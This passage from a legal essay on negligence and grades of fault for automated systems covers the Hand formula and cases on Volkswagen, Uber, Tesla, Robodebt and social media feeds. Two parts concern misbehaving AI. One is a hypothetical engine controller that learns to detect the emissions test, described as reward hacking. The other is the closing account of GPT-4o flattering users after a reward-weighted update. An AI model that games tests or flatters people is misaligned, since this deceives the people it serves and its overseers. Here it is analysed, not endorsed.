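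Lempert found that the two groups had received different information. The people judging in advance were told that derailments usually do little damage and that most of the cars were empty. They were also told twice that no train had ever derailed at the bridge. The people judging afterwards were told this only once and did not get the reassurance about damage. They also learned that the railway had already been found negligent, which suggested that it should have foreseen the accident. So the groups might have disagreed even without hindsight bias.

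The headline figures also included people told to answer as ordinary citizens. Among those told to act as jurors, the figure rose from 37 percent to 59 percent. Their average estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose from 37 percent to 56 percent. The judges' average rose almost as much, from 20 percent to 36 percent. Lempert accepted that hindsight bias is real but thought this study could not measure it.

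He also argued that an accident can improve an estimate of risk. Suppose that, before a model's release, its chance of causing a certain disaster in a year is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The best single estimate is 5.5 percent. If the disaster happens in the first year, 10 percent becomes ten times as likely as 1 percent, and the best estimate rises to about 9.2 percent. Raising the estimate that far is not a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly treats outcomes as possible evidence of the earlier risk and criticizes courts for handling them haphazardly.

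That does not remove the danger in a negligence case, where jurors must judge what estimate the developer should have made before release. But knowing about the accident may also help jurors. Lempert's example is the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. The explosion revealed a cause obvious enough that one might conclude an expert organisation that put safety first would have found it. An AI developer should likewise be compared with an expert developer, and jurors may underestimate what an expert could have known until someone explains how the failure happened.

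AI developers have one advantage over the railway here. If they keep the version of the model they released, experts can run the tests that were standard at the time and count how often the dangerous answer appears. The experts still know what they are looking for, so someone has to check whether a reasonable developer would have thought of the same tests. But hindsight distorts a measured failure rate less than it distorts a juror's impression of what was obvious.

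### The Hand formula

Once a risk is foreseeable, jurors must decide how much the developer should have done about it. Judge Learned Hand put the answer into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. If *P* is the probability of the injury, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of the precautions, a defendant is negligent for omitting them when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between *B* and the reduction in expected loss:

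*B* < (*P* before − *P* after) × *L*

Suppose a developer could run another safety test before releasing a model. The test would cost $2 million and the resulting delay another $10 million, so the burden, *B*, is $12 million. Without the test, the model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The test, and any repairs it prompts, would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The benefit is 1.5 percent of $1 billion, or $15 million. That is more than $12 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the delay instead cost $20 million, *B* would be $22 million and skipping the test would not be negligent.

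The answer changes when the delay costs more than $13 million. It is just as sensitive to the other figures. If the chance of disaster without the test were 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the test's benefit would be only $10 million, and the developer could skip it even with the shorter delay. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to reliably tell 1.5 percent from 2 percent.

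In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, participants received the costs and had to estimate only the probability. In a real case, each side hires experts, and the developer holds most of the data. It knows what the test costs, how often earlier tests found serious problems and what its managers expected from an early launch. Estimates the developer wrote down before release are especially useful, because nobody made them for the trial. Without them, jurors usually apply a general instruction about reasonable care without doing the calculation.

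The cost of delay is the easiest figure to inflate. If the model would help doctors treat patients, the public loses something real by waiting. But suppose $8 million of the $10 million is profit a rival would earn if it launched first. An economist would count that as a transfer between companies, not a loss to society, and would put the true burden of the test at $4 million. A developer will want to count the whole amount. If courts allow that, almost any delay will look too expensive when competition is fierce.

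The developer should also consider cheaper precautions. Releasing the model to 1,000 customers first might reveal most of the same problems for $1 million. If so, the excessive cost of a full test would not excuse a company that did neither. The engineer in the second *Wagon Mound* case was at fault for a similar reason, since even a small risk outweighed the cost of stopping the leak.

Even if skipping a test was negligent under the formula, the injured person must still connect the omission to the harm, which is the problem of proof that worries Weil. In the example, the test would have prevented three-quarters of the expected disasters, so it would probably have prevented this one. But suppose a test costing $5 million would have cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent. Skipping it would still be negligent, because it would have reduced the expected harm by $8 million, but it would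 have prevented only 40 percent of the disasters. The victims could therefore lose unless the court used one of the relaxed rules of proof that Ramakrishnan describes.

### What other developers do

Jurors who don't trust such numbers may prefer to ask what other companies do. Hand considered that question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Working radio receivers would have let the crews hear the forecasts and take shelter. Although most tug owners did not supply receivers, Hand held the owners of these two tugs liable. He said ordinary practice is often good evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

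An AI developer therefore cannot defend itself simply by proving that none of its rivals tested for the same problem. Nor is it a defence that they all build opaque models, an argument Abungu anticipates. Custom counts for more against a company that falls below it. If five competitors test their chatbots on simulated users with eating disorders, a sixth that does not will struggle to argue that the danger was obscure or the test impractical.

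Industry custom may matter more for AI than for older products because there are fewer detailed rules. Ramakrishnan calls American regulation of powerful AI models before their release "anemic" and expects tort law to govern much of what regulation does not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. California's SB 53 now imposes duties of this sort on the largest developers.

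Such a framework can help either side. A company that followed a demanding one has good evidence of care. But the document shows that the company foresaw the hazards it lists and considered the tests practical. If managers then skipped a promised test to meet a launch date, jurors will probably want to know why. American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence without treating every breach as negligence, partly because they don't want to penalise companies for aiming higher than the law requires.

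The frameworks also focus mainly on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company could follow its framework fully and never test how its chatbot talks to someone who has stopped eating. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it, so common practice among developers is better evidence of reasonable care when outsiders have examined that practice.

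### Should AI developers be judged like doctors?

Courts have traditionally made an exception to *The T.J. Hooper* for professionals. A doctor who gives a treatment that competent doctors customarily use is not negligent merely because jurors would have preferred another. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi considers whether people who build AI models should have the same protection.

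Choi thinks the professional standard suits work that is essential to society, can cause severe harm, and has no single method that experts agree is correct. If jurors could choose between competing methods after every bad result, competent people might abandon the work. He thinks conventional software development fits this description fairly well, because its experts still disagree about how to write safe programs. The standard would also let developers try different safety methods while the science is unsettled, if they met a minimum level of competence.

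Choi doubts that AI developers qualify for the professional standard yet. In 2024 he did not consider AI services essential, so he thought society could manage with fewer of them. That premise is weaker now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. He also argues that deep learning relies on more uniform methods than ordinary programming, which may make it easier for experts to agree on basic standards. Where they agree, jurors can apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. Choi would start with strict liability while AI is new, and later reserve the professional standard for questions on which experts still disagree and developers must use their judgement.

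Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that doctors need a licence, owe duties to individual patients and can lose the right to practise, whereas AI developers have no equivalent licence and set their customs while racing one another to release products. Under a professional standard, the company that skipped the $12 million test could escape liability by showing that a respectable group of developers would have skipped it too, even though the test was worth $15 million.

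## How were earlier failures in cars and public benefits classified?

Courts, prosecutors and public inquiries have judged the people behind several automated systems. Four cases have unusually full records: Volkswagen's emissions software, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Tesla's Autopilot and Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Volkswagen and Robodebt cases are easier to judge because neither system depended on machine learning. In each, people wrote the harmful rule and other people approved it.

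### Volkswagen's software for passing tests

American regulators measured a new car's emissions by running it on rollers, called a dynamometer, through a published pattern of speeds. They wanted cars that were clean on the road, but a manufacturer only had to produce a clean result on the rollers, and Volkswagen exploited that difference.

According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine that had to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, they wrote software that recognised the published speed pattern of the emissions test. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limits during a test, but cut back the emissions controls on the road, where the car released up to 40 times the permitted amount.

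According to the Justice Department, the head of engine development chaired a meeting where colleagues disagreed about the project, and he let it go ahead knowing the cars could pass emissions tests only by cheating. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers refined the software, partly by making it check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars and said the update would improve durability and emissions.

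The same year, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in tests. For the next 18 months, employees gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Employees kept deleting files even after that, according to the company's general counsel, as reported in FOX 9's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules*.

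In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiring to defraud the government and Volkswagen's customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice, and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over about 590,000 cars. The Los Angeles Times put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, including repairs and buy-backs. IAV, a company that helped build the software, agreed to a $35 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. A grand jury also indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees, but the company's plea did not prove the charges against them.

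Volkswagen acted with intent, the highest grade of fault. It intended to deceive regulators and customers, and it knew that its cars would pollute more than the law allowed. But prosecutors did not accuse it of wanting to make anyone ill, and they did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill.

The cars' behaviour alone would not have established that grade. Suppose engineers had trained an engine controller to do well on the emissions test and to drive well on the road, and it had learned to tell the two apart without anyone planning it. The cars would have been just as dirty, but researchers would call the controller's behaviour reward hacking, and Volkswagen's fault would have depended on whether its engineers checked road emissions and what they did about the results. The meeting in which a manager approved the cheating, and the years of false explanations, rule out that possibility.

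### Uber's missing rule about jaywalkers

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The driving system reported no sensor failures.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Uber's software predicted where things would move partly by assigning them goals. The software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it, for example, but gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying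 that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The lack of a rule about jaywalking pedestrians was a literal specification gap, but it may not have been the decisive fault. The software could still predict that people would cross the road if it tracked their movement and consistently recognised them as pedestrians, but it never recognised Herzberg as one. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling for a while on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. A rule about jaywalking pedestrians would not have applied to something classified as a bicycle.

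The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for one second, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. Afterwards, it could not stop in time without exceeding Uber's braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was travelling at 39 miles an hour when Vasquez grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

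Uber largely left jaywalkers out of its software, but it could not plausibly deny having foreseen them. It trained its safety drivers to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The test car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers switched it off whenever their system was driving. They did so because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had its reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation,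 got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out which braking commands should take priority, and left Volvo's system on.

Until autumn 2017, Uber also put two people in each car. It cut this to one so it could run more cars, after giving drivers a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of drivers, and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Every car had a camera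 pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

On these facts, Herzberg's family had a strong case that Uber was negligent. They could also have argued that it was reckless, because it knew that some drivers used their phones and could easily have checked its own recordings. Uber would have answered that it disciplined the drivers it caught, which showed it was not indifferent. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with the family, so no court ruled on these arguments. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and a federal statute bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages over the same accident.

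The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to charge the company. In a letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons and considered only criminal charges, so the letter is poor evidence that Uber took reasonable care. She returned the question of charging the driver to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen.

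Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines that offence as "recklessly endangering another person" with a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore accepted a lesser crime but a higher grade of fault, recklessness rather than negligence. The criminal record of Herzberg's death contains no offence by Uber.

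### Tesla's share of a driver's mistake

Tesla's Autopilot also relied on an attentive person at the wheel, in this case a customer. The version in a 2019 Model S combined adaptive cruise control, collision warnings and lane-keeping assistance. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo.

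The gap here was between what Autopilot could safely do and what drivers would leave to it. Tesla argued that it had never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's judgement and attention. But the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) points out that Tesla makes bold claims in its descriptions of Autopilot. Customers who believe those claims are more likely to look away, which makes their inattention easier to foresee.

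Earlier crashes had also given Tesla notice that drivers were making the same kind of mistake with Autopilot, well before McGee reached for his phone. The NTSB investigated a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 involving a Tesla on Autopilot. It found that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

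In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

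By awarding punitive damages, the jury judged Tesla's conduct to be much worse than ordinary carelessness. Florida law allows these damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety.

Tesla blames McGee alone, and has said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for one crash, while the grade of fault depends on what each party knew and did about the risk, so a company could be responsible for a third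 of a crash and still have consciously disregarded the danger.

After the verdict, Tesla asked the trial judge to order a new trial or throw out the award. Failing that, it asked the judge to cut total compensatory damages to at most $69 million, which would have reduced its own share to about $23 million, according to Newsio's *Tesla asks for $243 million verdict to be tossed* (2025). It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award would exceed a cap based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million, but not one based on the full $129 million, which would be $387 million.

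Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and in July several business groups and Florida's attorney general filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

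The Chamber objects to what it calls a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", which is a fair worry if jurors can demand any safety device anyone has thought of. But industry custom has not been a complete defence since Learned Hand's decision about tugs without radios, and two years before this crash the NTSB had asked manufacturers to improve driver monitoring. If the appeals court strikes out only the punitive damages, Tesla's fault would be reduced to something like ordinary negligence or a defective design, although the facts of the crash would be the same.

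### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. But benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. The calculation could produce a debt even if she had reported everything correctly. It would have been accurate only for people with steady incomes, which many people who claim benefits for part of a year do not have.

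People could find this problem without testing a complicated model. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The preface to its report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The commission also found that the method broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

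Officials had many warnings. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging while the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality, and it found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem hidden, InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reported. The commission also accused a minister, Stuart Robert, of publicly defending the debts with "statistics which he knew could not be right", according to the Goulburn Post. Robert replied that he had worked to obtain legal advice and close the scheme.

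The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). The government also cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle an appeal in the class action. The settlements compensated people without a trial over what officials had known. A ruling that a scheme is unlawful also does not establish whether its designers were careless or dishonest.

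The National Anti-Corruption Commission came closer to that question in a second inquiry, into six people referred to it in a sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report. It published its findings on 11 March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, names the two officials. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a general manager in the department that developed the scheme, intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing a Cabinet submission. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in that other department, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

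The best-known of the four people the anti-corruption commission cleared was Scott Morrison, who proposed the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the new findings clear him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled the Cabinet. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

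Those findings would not settle a negligence claim, because the commission was deciding whether six people were corrupt, and an honest minister can still fail to ask an obvious question. The Robodebt evidence supports different grades of fault for different people and times. Choosing the method looks careless at the very least, because simple arithmetic is enough to find the error. Anyone who continued with it despite knowing about the repeated tribunal decisions seems to have consciously taken a risk. Withnell and Wilson misled people intentionally, but that does not mean they wanted welfare recipients to suffer.

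### Who carried the blame for the design

Lying raised the grade of fault more than the severity of the harm did. Volkswagen's obstruction charge and both corruption findings over Robodebt concern what people did to hide a design. It is usually easier to prove that someone misled a regulator than to prove what they expected a rule to do. Uber's decisions contributed to a death, but it made them for reasons that were at least partly technical, and the NTSB did not accuse it of hiding them. A company that takes a serious risk openly may therefore be treated less harshly than one that lies about a smaller risk.

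Having a person at the wheel made the two companies whose cars killed people seem less at fault. In Tempe, Uber's engineers had decided that for one second only Vasquez would be able to brake, and she is the only person convicted. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in that position. This is a good objection to the design but only a partial defence of Vasquez, who was watching television after promising to monitor the road. Her fault does not excuse Uber either. The NTSB found that research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so a company that uses a person as its last safeguard should expect that person's attention to wander. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime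 if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The Miami jury could divide the fault, which Polk could not. It assigned two-thirds to McGee and still held Tesla responsible for relying on him. A prosecutor can charge both a company and its employee but must prove a crime against each, and the employee's mistake is often easier to prove, especially when a camera has recorded it.

Robodebt had no equivalent of a car's driver, so the people closest to the error were the welfare recipients. The government had launched the scheme to detect suspected fraud and non-compliance. When the income-averaging rule produced a false debt, the notice made the debt look like the recipient's fault.

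## How have courts handled social media feeds and chatbots said to maximise engagement?

Social media companies want people to keep using their feeds, whereas no Australian official claimed to want Robodebt to invent debts. Lawyers for injured children argue that the feeds caused harm by achieving the companies' goal. The companies track engagement, meaning how often people open an app, how long they stay, and how much they click, post and reply. In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta, and one of them also found against Google's YouTube. People suing OpenAI make a similar argument about ChatGPT but have not yet proved it.

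### Seven questions for a jury

The Los Angeles case, *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar suits are worth. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, began using YouTube at 6. Sources differ on whether she joined Instagram at 9 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*) or 11 (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*). She said that endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters made her use the apps compulsively, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

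On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jurors answered seven questions about each company. The first two in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. Two were whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether it knew or should have known that users would not realise this. The last three were whether Meta failed to warn users adequately, whether a reasonable platform would have warned them, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

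The jurors answered yes to every question, and gave the same seven answers in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Only nine of the twelve had to agree on each claim, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Good Morning America reported that ten sided with K.G.M. on every question.

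Some published accounts of the verdict are wrong or go too far. Chakraborty, in *Jury Verdict*, wrote that jurors found neither company negligent in designing or operating its platform and blamed them only for failing to warn. The signed forms contradict this. But the first question asked about "design or operation" together, so the forms don't show whether the jurors objected to the features themselves, the way the companies ran them, or both.

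The jury found negligence, and the verdict forms contained no question about a product defect. The case therefore does not establish that a feed is a product, or that a company can be liable for one without being negligent, although Michigan Public described the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products.

The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. They made Meta responsible for 70 percent of each award and YouTube for 30 percent, so Meta owes $4.2 million in total and YouTube owes $1.8 million.

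The jurors could award punitive damages only because they also found, by clear and convincing evidence, that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*). The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) that the jury had found all three, but any one was enough. Malice in California includes a conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jurors did not need to believe that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt a child.

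These two answers matter more for the grade of fault than the other fourteen. A company that "should have known" of a danger is negligent, and the jurors could have answered the first seven questions on that basis. To find conscious disregard, they had to believe that someone senior had actually understood the risk.

### What the documents proved

K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own documents. One contained the sentence "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. The Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial* lists internal messages from 2015 about reversing a decline in teenage use, a 2018 presentation on retaining underage users, and a 2019 study, commissioned by Instagram, in which teenagers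 described their use in terms that suggested compulsion.

Most of these documents show that Meta wanted young users to keep coming back. They are good evidence of deliberate design, but a company can want teenage customers without knowing that its product makes them ill. The 2019 study is better evidence of what Meta knew because it concerned how teenagers experienced the app. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that K.G.M.'s lawyers were mischaracterising the documents.

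Zuckerberg also asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. He was in effect defending the objective. If people leave apps that make them unhappy, then time spent is a fair measure of whether an app is good for them, and a company that maximises time spent will roughly maximise the benefit to users. K.G.M.'s answer was that compulsive use makes time spent a poor measure of benefit. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many people had liked her posts, and that she found it hard to concentrate on anything else. A person can behave like that without enjoying it much, but a company that used engagement to measure satisfaction would count her as very satisfied.

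The companies mainly disputed causation. Meta pointed to medical records indicating that K.G.M. had suffered emotional and physical abuse at home, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media. Its data showed that she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That figure is a serious problem for a claim about endless scrolling, but it excludes the rest of YouTube, whose autoplay feature she also complained about.

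Under California law she had to prove that the apps were a substantial factor, not that they were the only cause or the main one. That helps people whose troubles have several causes, as most teenagers' troubles do. It also means that the verdict, in which ten jurors sided with one young woman, shows little about how much feeds harm children in general. ABA Journal noted that social media addiction has no agreed definition.

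### Design or content?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore challenged the features that delivered the posts, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos.

After the verdict, Meta again argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photographs and not from Instagram's design, according to Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm. The argument has some merit, because people wouldn't scroll for hours through a feed without posts, and a recommendation algorithm holds their attention by choosing posts they will want to see.

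Kuhl rejected it on 9 June 2026, when she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached the same conclusion about YouTube. Insurance Journal (2026) reported her view that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices. Her reasoning resembles Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between an app and its words, but Kuhl went further because she was ruling after a trial and not on allegations.

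She also upheld the punitive damages. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, she found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for young people's rights and safety. She also wrote that there was evidence YouTube had put its profits ahead of their safety. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), a more neutral summary, also reports that she found ample support for the award.

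A judge who reviews a verdict this way asks only whether the evidence could support it, so Kuhl's ruling confirms the facts less strongly than the quotations suggest. Appeal judges will also defer to the jury on the facts, but they can interpret Section 230 for themselves, which is probably the companies' best hope. Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

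### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023 after his staff went undercover on Facebook and Instagram to investigate child sex trafficking. Jurors heard that Meta had ignored repeated warnings, and that it encrypted chats by default even though people inside the company had warned this would make predators harder to investigate. They deliberated for less than a day and found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children.

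Crowell & Moring explain that the $375 million is a penalty of $5,000 per violation, the most the law allows, which implies 75,000 violations. The sum therefore does not measure how badly anyone was hurt, although many reports call it damages. The case depended mainly on the difference between what Meta told the public and what it knew, and little on an engagement objective, so the verdict is better evidence of deception than of a badly chosen measure of success.

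*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes a much larger case that settled before a verdict. In August 2026 a federal trial began in Oakland over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that Meta had designed its apps to hook children, misled the public about the harm and collected data from children under 13. Less than ten days later, on 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas made its own agreement for more than $1 billion.

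The settlement does not establish whether Meta was at fault. Meta continues to deny wrongdoing, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a company sure of its innocence might have paid to avoid that risk. The agreement needed approval from the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

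Under the agreement, teenagers would generally get no more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). These limits would restrict how far Meta can pursue its objective with teenagers, but wouldn't change the objective itself. By agreeing to them, Meta made it harder for other platforms to argue that such limits are impractical.

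Meta would pay about $12 billion over ten years under its settlement, and another $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements and adopt similar restrictions, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The condition addresses competition, since a company that limits teenagers' use by itself may lose them to a rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of pressure structural, and a verdict against one defendant does little to relieve it.

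Smaller cases have also been settled. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school district case due for a federal trial, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Each settlement keeps more of a company's internal documents from being published, so outsiders learn less about what it knew.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

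The K.G.M. jury heard about companies that chose engagement as a goal. OpenAI, by contrast, says nobody intended ChatGPT to become too eager to please, and it has described in unusual detail how this happened. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the chatbot was praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* in April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* in May.

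When OpenAI trains a model, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

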